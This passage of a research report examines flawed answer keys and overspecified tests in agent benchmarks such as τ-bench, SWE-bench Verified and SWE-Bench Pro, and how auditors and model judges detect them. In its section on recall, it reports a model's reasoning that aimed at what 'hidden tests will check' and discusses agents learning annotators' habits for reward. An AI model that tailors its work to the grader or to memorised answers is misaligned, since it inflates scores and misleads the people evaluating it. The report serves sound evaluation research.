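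These caps can't come from treating every underspecified task as impossible. That would have capped the scores at 38% and 54%, and all three tested models scored higher than that on the original tasks. GPT-5 passed 77.1% of the retail tasks, or about 89 of 115. Even if it passed all 62 tasks with adequate instructions, it must also have passed about 27 of the other 53. Open instructions make scores noisier, but the agent often still has a fair chance of matching the annotator by luck or shared habit. An agent that follows the rules usually can't pass a task whose answer key is wrong.

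The corrections they list for individual tasks fit this reading. They list 24 for the airline and 18 for the shop, leaving out tasks where they changed only the instruction. The corrections fall roughly into the following groups, based on how they affect the end state.

| Effect of the correction | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces an end state they judged wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Accepts additional end states | 3 | 2 |
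| Changes only the order of calls, the route to the same result, or look-ups and calculations | 3 | 8 |

If the wrong end states alone made tasks impossible, the caps would be 64% and 93%, which is close to the published estimates.

Eleven of the 42 corrections probably make no difference to a grader that compares databases. In one retail task, the correction lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence, which the original grader presumably already allowed. An auditor who compares lists of tool calls will find faults that don't affect the resulting databases.

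Only five corrections add acceptable end states, but incidental choices may still be common in τ-bench because most underspecified tasks got a different repair. At least 7 of the 31 airline tasks and 35 of the 53 retail tasks aren't in the list of corrected answers, so any repair to them must have changed the instruction. The counts can't show how many of those changes added an invented preference to fit the recorded value.

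Some of the corrections are also disputable. In one airline task, the customer claims to have received approval by phone for a cancellation. In the original answer, the agent looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged, while in the corrected answer the agent cancels it. A second auditor could reasonably prefer the original, because a customer's claim isn't proof of approval.

### What the rescoring measures

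Cuadron and colleagues then ran three models on both versions of the benchmark. The results are averages over three runs, without the safeguards that are the paper's main subject.

| Model | Airline, original (%) | Airline, corrected (%) | Retail, original (%) | Retail, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

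GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. A developer who relied on the original scores would have ranked these models badly, at least for work like the corrected tasks.

The corrected version has new answer keys, more accepted outcomes and longer instructions, so the 33.6-point rise doesn't isolate the effect of grading against one end state. A rough calculation suggests that the new keys account for much of the rise. If about 30% of the airline tasks were impossible before, and GPT-5 now passes those at its overall rate of 78.9%, they contribute about 24 points. That leaves about 10 points for the other changes and for chance, though the true split could be quite different.

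Someone repeating the exercise could measure these effects separately. Rescoring the stored attempts with corrected keys would show the effect of the wrong answers, and rescoring them again with additional outcomes accepted would show the effect of the strict comparisons. Measuring the effect of longer instructions would require new runs, because they change what the simulated customer says and therefore the whole conversation.

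### Later versions of the benchmark

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks instead of repairing them. The dropped tasks include some with faulty answer keys, some with unclear descriptions, and some that refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible. The 13 agents listed score between 32.1% and 83.1%, with a median of 65.4%. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which uses all 50 tasks, lists 13 agents with scores between 21.3% and 58.8% and a median of 47.2%.

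Dropping tasks avoids having to invent a customer's wishes, but it makes the higher scores hard to interpret. The excluded tasks may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to grading, and with 26 tasks left, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the original tasks underspecified, and Princeton removed only 24 tasks, so at least seven of those 31 remain.

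Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from ambiguous or unsupported requests. They filtered out tasks with noisy annotations, which left 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. Three teams have now each found fault with the answers or overall quality of about half the airline tasks, though their judgments may not be independent. Princeton links to Cuadron and colleagues' paper, and the number of tasks Princeton excludes equals the number of airline answers Cuadron's team corrected.

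Sierra has since put fixes from the benchmark's users into τ³-Bench, the official successor. Barres, an author of the intermediate version, gives its release date as 18 March 2026. Future AGI, a software vendor, quotes the project's count of more than 75 task fixes, including removing wrong expected actions, clarifying ambiguous instructions, fixing impossible constraints and adding missing fallback behaviour. This is the same mixture as before, without a count for each kind. The 2024 repository now has a notice that its tasks are out of date, so a τ-bench score means little without the version number.

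### Tool-calling and command-line benchmarks

Counting underspecified instructions shows how many tasks could produce a wrong verdict, but auditors have to read what agents did to find out how often the verdicts are wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* for 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, with one agent per benchmark. Three experts read the conversation, tool calls and outputs, state changes and final reply, and judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

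| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Compares function calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-Bench retail | Compares databases and checks replies | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the attempt | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The two benchmarks that compare states had 51 disagreements in 312 tasks, or 16.3%. Using a model as the grader did not solve the problem. LiveMCPBench, which does this, had the highest disagreement rate, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 complete runs of the same setup, partly because the agent behaved differently each time.

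Vaghasiya and colleagues don't count how many of the 92 disagreements were valid alternative outcomes, but their figures for τ²-Bench give a ceiling. Eight of the 11 disagreements there were false negatives, so at most 8 of 112 attempts (7%) reached an acceptable end state that the grader refused. The real number is probably lower, because the false negatives also include failed checks on the agent's wording. In their example, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled trips. The database matched, and the fault was a wrong answer key. (The example is about flights, although they present it as a retail task, so the breakdown by benchmark needs some caution.)

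A ceiling of 7% is compatible with Cuadron and colleagues' judgment that 46% of retail instructions were underspecified. An agent may guess the recorded value, or the simulated customer may supply it when asked. An expert may also decide that charging the wrong card is a real failure, even though the instruction didn't say which card to use. And the audit used only one agent, Kimi-K2.6, so the count leaves out acceptable outcomes that it never reached.

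The grader's error labels are a poor substitute for reading the attempts. On 50 of the BFCL tasks, the grader failed 25 attempts and labelled 20 of them as state mismatches. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that this label covered missing actions as well as differences in punctuation and in fields unrelated to the request. Some comparisons required a whole object to match when only part of it mattered. The researchers don't report how many of the 20 fell under each.

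The two audits of retail tasks may conflict on what a correct outcome is. Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from a recorded answer because the agent goes on to transfer the customer to a human. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who asks to return two orders, but the agent transfers the customer without returning anything, and they call the resulting pass a false positive. The descriptions are too short to establish whether these are the same task, but an audit needs a written rule about when a transfer counts as success.

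The review took annotators 89 hours in total, or about 10.8 minutes a task. If all three annotators read every attempt, each averaged under four minutes a task. At this rate, reviewing a set of 50 tasks takes about nine hours, not counting blind solutions. A training set of several thousand tasks would need to be sampled at random. Checking 100 tasks would take about 18 hours, and if 20 of them proved faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole set would run from about 13% to 29%.

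Similar faults also affect agents that use a computer's command line. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in its May revision. Most of the representative combinations of agent and model scored higher afterwards, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. As with τ-bench, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the fixes.

### How much is ambiguity?

An audit of ELT-Bench gives a more detailed breakdown and appears to show a smaller role for unclear instructions. In this benchmark, an agent has to copy data from several sources into a warehouse and transform it into new tables, and the grader compares each column with recorded values. Zanoli and colleagues examined the 660 columns that didn't match when an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each mismatch and tried to find a query that reproduced the recorded values.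 A data engineer then reviewed every diagnosis and assigned a cause.

| Cause | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 442 | 67.0% |
| Comparison too strict | 156 | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Wrong recorded value | 30 | 4.5% |

One ambiguous description asks for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season". Seasons span two calendar years, and the agent chose 2009/10 while the recorded outcome used 2010/11. The 4.8% figure is a reason not to blame every failure on an unclear task. At least by this count, the agent was at fault in two-thirds of the mismatches.

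The unit of counting makes a large difference, however. Of the 81 failed tasks behind these columns, 67 (82.7%) had at least one fault in the benchmark, but only 12 had no agent errors. A table passes only if all its columns match, so a few faulty columns can affect many verdicts. The audit's figures of 4.8%, 33% and 82.7% are all accurate, but each cited alone could leave a very different impression.

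The 4.8% also leaves out many details that the instructions didn't settle. Zanoli and colleagues class a comparison as too strict when the agent's answer means the same as the recorded one but takes a different form. For a column described as a country's "GNP growth rate", the agent gave Aruba's as 0.0441, while the recorded answer was 4.41. The description didn't say which form to use, so the annotator's choice of percentages looks incidental. Other cases in this class involve row order or the treatment of missing values, where the task didn't specify either. Adding the whole class to the ambiguous descriptions gives 28.4%, which is too high because some of the mismatches came from rounding tolerances or duplicate rows in the recorded data. On Zanoli and colleagues' classification, the share of mismatches that come from unsettled details is therefore between 4.8% and 28.4%.

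The count of agent errors may also be too high. The investigating model could see the recorded values, and for 630 of the 660 columns it found a query that reproduced them exactly. This shows that some reading of the task leads to the recorded answer, but a different reading could be just as good. In six of the supposed agent errors, the agent generated identifiers by a different method from the annotator's, and the annotator's method could easily be another incidental choice. Three annotators who classified 50 of the columns agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, but they worked from the same model-written reports, so they could have shared the model's mistakes.

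A separate check on a small sample also suggests that the two-thirds figure is better treated as an upper estimate. After loosening the comparison, Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers judge a sample of columns without knowing the grader's verdicts. The engineers agreed with all 20 sampled changes from mismatch to match. But of the 15 sampled columns that still failed, they judged at least 7 equivalent to the recorded values. (The paper is inconsistent here, since it also puts the grader's agreement with the engineers on these columns at zero, which would make all 15 equivalent.)

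Unlike the τ-bench re-audit, this one measured the effect of each repair separately. The agent originally passed 46 of 203 tables. Loosening the comparison to accept equivalent answers raised this to 61, removing the 30 unreliable columns instead raised it to 50, and doing both raised it to 66. Most of the gain therefore came from the looser comparison.

Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous descriptions unchanged, arguing that agents should handle unclear requirements. That is reasonable, but the grader accepts only one reading of "the 2010 season". An agent could therefore fail after recognising the ambiguity, choosing 2009/10 and explaining why, or pass because it happened to choose 2010/11 without noticing the ambiguity.

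## Auditing coding tasks graded by hidden tests

Comparing end states field by field doesn't work for code, because two programmers who fix the same bug rarely write the same lines. Coding benchmarks therefore run the agent's program and check what it does. An agent graded this way doesn't have to reproduce the developer's fix, but it does have to satisfy every assertion in the tests. (An assertion is a single check, for example that a function returns 3.)

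### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. It uses issues, which are bug reports and feature requests posted on GitHub, from 12 open-source Python projects. It includes only issues that a developer had resolved with a pull request, a proposed change that the project then merged.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the benchmark's builders divide each case. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the change. The developer's code becomes the reference fix, the counterpart of a recorded outcome. The tests that came with that code are used to grade the agent's work, and the agent never sees them.

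The grader has two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on both and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The attempt fails if any test in either group fails.

Builders normally accept a task once they confirm that the reference fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows that an agent can pass, but not that every correct fix will. The customer-service tasks had the same problem.

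### How one fix becomes the standard

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm the change they just made. A task builder who reuses those tests applies them to changes the developer never considered.

In the issue for the task pylint-4551, a user wants pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to read type hints, the notes in the code that record what kind of value a variable holds. The diagram would then show something like `a : String`. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden tests import it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name in the same file as the developer's, Python can't load the test file, and the attempt fails before any test checks a diagram.

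The second example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). In django-16667, a date-selection control in web forms crashes when a request contains a very large year, month or day. The issue describes the crash to be fixed but doesn't specify what the control should return instead. The hidden test requires exactly the string "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values would stop the crash and match how the control already handles other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

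The function name and the string are both incidental choices, and the tests that require them are overspecified. The developers still had good reason to write them, because checking for the exact output guards the project against accidental changes. Such a test becomes unfair only when someone uses it to grade a programmer who has never seen that output.

Other tests require behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. The developer behind sympy-18199 fixed three problems with one mathematical function in a single pull request, but the task's instruction describes only one. Agents often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

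This kind of fault was the most common in Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents. About half of the faulty tasks tested behaviour that the issue didn't describe. Unstated function names or interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. As with the bookings, different faults need different repairs. A test that requires a particular function name could be loosened, while the instruction should mention the other two problems in sympy if the builder wants them fixed.

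### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained.

The auditors ran OpenAI's o3 model 64 times on the tasks and picked out 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every problem they raised. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

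- In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests were too *narrow*, meaning that they enforced implementation details, as in pylint-4551.
- In 18.8% (26 tasks), the tests were too *wide*, meaning that they checked functions the issue didn't describe, as in sympy-18199.
- The other 5.1% (7 tasks) had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, not to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a task hard, so selecting tasks by difficulty picks out a disproportionate number of faulty ones. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of Verified. If some of the 362 have the same faults, the share is higher, but this audit can't show by how much.

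Other counts also show that faults are concentrated in the tasks that agents fail. *PAIChecker* (2026) examined all 500 Verified tasks for mismatches between the issue and the pull request, such as tests that require the exact wording of a new error message. It reports a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, 14 (41%) had a mismatch, compared with 54 of the other 466 (12%). Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. Of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

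Earlier estimates for Verified were much lower. Brand and Denain took the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, examined 40, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. They tried to be strict enough to give an upper bound, but OpenAI's 82 tasks already exceed it. Some of the difference is probably because their sample excluded faulty tasks that any of the five agents had solved. The reviewers may also have applied different standards. Brand and Denain note that their estimate would be nearer 5% if reviewers gave more weight to what an expert in the repository would know.

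### The replacement benchmark

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task adds a human-written list of requirements to the issue, along with the interfaces of new functions. In principle these additions prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551, because the agent learns the names the tests use.

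OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, started its audit from the whole public set of 731 tasks instead of the hard ones. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts, and two reviews of these tasks then ran in parallel. In one, agents with access to the repository ran tests and inspected failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the pipeline's analysis. The first review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set) and the second 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

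"Broken" covers more than "overspecified". It also includes tasks with misleading instructions and tasks whose tests check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The share of tasks whose tests reject correct work is therefore lower than the headline figures, though the filter may also have missed some tasks.

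The July audit also renamed the "narrow tests" category to "overly strict tests" and the "wide tests" category to "underspecified prompts". The second change attributes the problem to the instruction instead of the test, but the old and new names both describe a test that requires something the agent had no way to know.

Two teams have since repaired the benchmark. Zheng, Shang and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in September 2026. According to Aggarwal and Hu, they collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102. Of those, 75 had overly narrow tests, which is 10% of the public set. This count misses tasks whose faults nobody reported.

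Zheng's team also blocked access to sites that host code. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 186 of one model's passes then became failures, and 15 failures became passes. Auditors who use pass rates to find faulty tasks should take this into account, because an agent that can look up the original fix, or recalls it from training, can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions.

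Dan and colleagues carried out the second repair, reviewing all 731 tasks and repairing or discarding 480. The largest group, 247 tasks, had defects in the grading setup or the software environment. In 141 tasks (19%), the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instruction didn't state. The requirement lists had evidently not solved the problem, though many of the missing items were small, such as an exact value or an ordering.

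### Two model judges and one question

Reviews by five or six engineers per task are too expensive to repeat for every new benchmark, let alone for a training set with thousands of tasks. Aggarwal and Hu tested whether models can do the first review. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the instruction, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The models then judged whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all of those fixes would pass the fail-to-pass tests.

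The prompt rules out contrived fixes and fixes that handle only the literal example in the issue. The judge lists everything that the tests require and marks each item as settled by the instruction, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open item, it has to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why none would. It then scores the task by its most overspecified assertion:

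| Score | What the tests check | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour described, almost word for word | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds wrongly, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires exact wording |
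| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private helper function |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately, and the task gets the lower score. Scores of 3 and 4 count as overspecified, so a task is flagged only if both models give it at least a 3.

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu took tasks with known answers from earlier work. The overspecified examples were tasks that all three of OpenAI's annotators had rejected for unfair tests, and the 75 tasks that Zheng's team had revised for being too narrow. The sound examples were Verified tasks that the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved with differing patches. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 40% of these tasks, froze it, and scored the remaining 206 once.

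On those 206 tasks, the pair flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%). The choice of judge mattered more than having a second one. Claude alone had the same two rates, while GPT alone flagged 94% of the overspecified tasks but also 18% of the sound ones. The pair flagged 78% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 97% of those from the original SWE-bench.

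Aggarwal and Hu then ran the judges on both benchmarks and flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). On Verified, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks could be harder for other reasons, which might explain part of this gap. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that annotators thought would take under 15 minutes and 58% of those that would take over an hour. But the gap remains above 50 points within every band of difficulty. Among the quickest tasks, agents solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and regraded the failed patches, 61% passed. So the flagged tests do seem to reject other fixes, although a patch that passes a looser test isn't necessarily correct.

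### How far to trust the flags

If the measured error rates held for all of Verified, about 16 of the 117 flags would be wrong, and the judges would have missed about 12 overspecified tasks. These errors nearly cancel out, so 23% would be a fair estimate of the share of tasks that are overspecified.

The same judges would be less useful on a cleaner set of tasks. If only 50 of 1,000 tasks were overspecified, the judges would flag about 45 of those and about 40 sound ones, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

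The judges' true error rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because the validation tasks were clear cases. On those tasks, the two models' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82. It fell to 0.61 on the whole of Verified, where their scores differed by at least two points on 11% of tasks. The 4% false-flag rate comes only from tasks that nearly every agent solved, so it is weak evidence about the rate on hard tasks. Aggarwal and Hu could not measure a false-flag rate for Pro because they had no Pro tasks that they knew to be sound.

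A more basic limit is that the judges see the instruction and the tests but not the repository. The question is about developers who work in the repository, so the judge has to use a few lines of surrounding test code to guess what those developers would know. If every error message in a project follows one template, that template may settle the exact wording of a new message, but a judge that can't see the other messages will flag the wording. Existing code can also count against the test. In django-16667, the way the control handles other invalid dates makes the alternative fix look more reasonable.

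The four false flags show how hard it can be to draw this line. The tests required a particular list order, an exact error message, a specific array shape, and a certain internal collection. The judges had found real choices that the instruction left open, yet nearly all the top agents chose what the tests required. The agents may have followed cues in the repository, shared the same habits, or seen the original fixes in training. In the last two cases, the test would still be unfair to a person who chose differently.

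Zhang and colleagues' audit deals with this limit more directly. Their judges saw the relevant repository code and didn't fault a task for testing a detail that a developer could infer from it, such as a naming convention. For each suspect assertion, a coding agent also had to write a *witness*, an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs in the suspect detail. The task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a witness that the model considered reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) were faulty by this standard. That is far above the 23% for Verified, perhaps because nobody had screened SWE-Gym by hand in the same way.

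Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but someone still has to decide whether it is a reasonable fix. Two of the paper's researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. In 33 cases (73%), both judged that neither the instruction nor the repository settled the detail. These included all 8 assertions from tasks the model had never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. People may therefore dispute about a quarter of the flags even with the repository available, mostly on tasks where the required detail is guessable.

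### Requirements that no test checks

Some details that an instruction leaves open do no harm until someone improves the tests to check them. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that the reference fix has but no official test checks, and that the instruction at most implies. They call an instruction with such a gap underspecified. OpenAI uses the word differently, because in the *TESTJACK* cases the official tests don't fail any solution over the detail.

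One example is a monitoring tool that reports a website as recovered after two successful checks in a row. The tool also reports a count of consecutive successes. The reference fix resets the count before reporting it, so it gives 0, while all seven audited attempts gave 2. Either value makes sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which one to report.

Yao and colleagues used models' attempts to judge whether an implied requirement is clear enough to hold against an agent. A model counts as skipping the required behaviour if most of its passing attempts lack it, and the instruction counts as underspecified if more than half of the models skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE were underspecified, as were 3 of 13 coding tasks from SkillsBench and both audited tasks from SWE-Marathon. The last two samples are tiny, but DeepSWE is informative because engineers wrote its tasks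 and tests from scratch and designed the tests to accept any valid implementation.

The rule takes little extra work where many attempts already exist, but it measures what models do, which can differ from what a reader could infer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a requirement and skip it, because training gives no credit for untested behaviour, or that several models may misread an instruction in the same way. Conversely, if most models share an arbitrary habit with the developer, the rule will count that habit as a requirement.

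Adding tests to catch incomplete fixes can easily turn these gaps into false negatives. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used models to strengthen the tests for all 500 Verified tasks. Manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 of them (10.6%) required details specific to the original fix, so new tests need the same audit as old ones.

### Dividing the work between models and engineers

A model judge is good enough for estimating how common overspecified tests are, ranking tasks by how likely they are to have such tests, and filtering a large pool where losing a sound task does little harm. Aggarwal and Hu's judges cost $94 for 1,343 tasks, or about seven cents each. But anyone who drops the flagged tasks should check what is left. Because the judges flag over half of the longest tasks, the remaining set will be easier and may no longer contain much of the work it was meant to represent.

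Engineers cost far more. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. That is worth paying in a few situations:

- Someone is about to edit a task or publish a claim about it. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, though 26 of those flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution, which is a different fault.
- The two judges disagree, or the flagged detail might follow from the repository.
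- No agent has ever solved the task. Faults are common there, and a wrong verdict would hide either a broken test or a real weakness in the agents.
- The judges cleared the task. A random sample of these is the only way to learn what the judges miss. Of the 119 instructions that Dan and colleagues repaired for unstated requirements, confirmed flags led to only 25, and a final review of the whole set led to the other 94.

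Reading strong agents' failures helps here too. It turned up 39 of the 200 flagged tasks. A comparison of instructions, tests and reference fixes had missed these 39. In one of them, the tests expected an application to appear as `Sample`, while agents that followed the instruction reported `Sample.app`.

To tell a convention from an arbitrary choice, an engineer should search the repository as it stood before the fix, since later versions contain the answer. The engineer should identify the file and line that set the precedent and check that it settles the exact detail the test requires. In pylint-4551, the tests import `get_annotation` and `get_visibility`. If `get_visibility` already existed before the fix, it might suggest starting a new name with `get_`, but it wouldn't settle the rest of the name or whether the fix needs a separate function at all.

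If no precedent settles the detail, the engineer can write a witness, a fix that follows the issue and the project's habits but handles that detail differently, and run the tests on it. If the tests reject the witness but a maintainer would have gladly merged it, the test is overspecified. If the witness looks odd beside the surrounding code, the test is probably enforcing a convention and should stay as it is.

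When opinions differ, a second engineer can solve the task blind, as in an audit of end states. Dan and colleagues used this check on their edited instructions and released each edit only if the engineer's solution passed.

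## Testing whether an agent has learned the annotator's choices

An audit can show that a task requires a detail that neither the instruction nor the rules specify. Some agents supply the detail anyway, and we can't tell from a passing result how they arrived at it. Aggarwal and Hu give three explanations for coding agents: the agent guessed the detail, inferred it from the repository, or recalled it from training. An agent trained against recorded outcomes may also have learned to choose what the annotators usually chose, since that earns the most reward.

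How to interpret the score depends on which explanation is right. An agent that infers details from its surroundings can do the same in the next repository. Recall helps only on tasks whose solutions the model has already seen, so it inflates the score on public benchmarks. Lucky guesses mostly add noise. A habit is the hardest to notice, because it also raises the score on new, private tasks if the same annotators wrote them.

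The explanations predict different results when someone changes the task:

| Why the agent matched | Same task, repeated | Repository or database hidden | New tasks, same annotators | New tasks, other annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Matches sometimes | No change | Matches sometimes | Matches sometimes |
| Inference from local convention | Matches steadily | Matches fall | Still matches | Still matches |
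| Recall | Matches steadily | Still matches | Matches fall | Matches fall |
| Habit learned from annotators | Matches when they made their usual choice | Mostly still matches | Still matches | Matches fall |

Real agents will show mixtures of these. A convention that nearly everyone follows would also persist through all four changes, whether or not the agent learned it from these annotators.

### What GPT-5.2 remembered about Django

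The strongest observation so far is about recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model wrote of an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the repository was a development version of Django 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet, and decided to implement it. It then wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

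The model recalled the name from memory here, and the repository's version was a reason to use it. The remark about hidden tests shows that the model was also taking the grader into account, but we can't tell from one sentence whether it learned to do that from reward. OpenAI quotes the reasoning for this task only, so some of the other 30 passes could be guesses or good inferences.

### Probing for memorised fixes

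OpenAI tested how widespread such memorization was by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized, and could change its prompts or supply the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained. Where the evidence was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

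All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for certain tasks:

- GPT-5.2 saw a snippet saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that an Astropy fix had changed, and quoted the four changed lines and the comment above them.
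- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the new pattern for checking usernames.

OpenAI also says that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, because they have details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit. It gives no figures for this and doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall. The claim is plausible, but recall could also help on well-specified tasks by showing the model which file to edit. If the missing details are the main benefit, recall should raise the pass rate more on tasks whose tests require such details than on other tasks.

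Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide half of the data that comparison needs. Human experts revealed each Verified issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the repository, and recorded when its answers contained task-specific facts it hadn't been told. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of tasks. This figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well might infer. On more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled the content of the fix or the tests, which is where details like `edit_only` would appear. Comparing these records with Aggarwal and Hu's flags for the same 500 tasks would test OpenAI's claim directly.

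Chen and colleagues then altered the repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fix. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming accounted for much of the fall (6.0 to 7.4 points) in the three models where they tested each change separately. Rewording the issue made almost no difference.

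Familiar names may help an agent recall the fix, or just help it navigate the code. Renaming can also disrupt inference, because an agent that names a new function after its neighbours may now choose a name that fails the original tests. As a check, Chen and colleagues altered 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and that model's pass rate stayed at 17.27%. This counts against the idea that the changes simply made tasks harder, but the sample is small. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have meant solving about 14 tasks instead of 19.

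Comparing passing solutions with the recorded fix takes less work, but it reveals less. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does this for a newer set of coding tasks and finds no sign that agents copied whole fixes, but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. A solution can differ from the recorded fix on nearly every line and still contain the one remembered name that the tests require. *SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation before it released Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores.

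All of this is evidence of recall from training data. A model can learn about `edit_only` from release notes, without a grader ever rewarding it for using the name. Probing for memorised fixes would also miss a habit learned through reward, because an agent with such a habit favours certain choices on tasks it has never seen.

### Choices that nearly every agent shares

Agreement between agents is even weaker evidence. Nearly all the top agents passed the four sound tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged, even though the issues didn't specify the required details.

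On average, two passing patches for the same task had at most half of their combined changed lines in common. The agents were therefore not all reproducing one memorised patch, though they could still have remembered the critical detail. Shared convention explains the result just as well. If the agents and the original developer all learned from the same public Python code, they would often order a list the same way, even if no one had trained the agents on this developer's choices.

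### Models that recognise the writer

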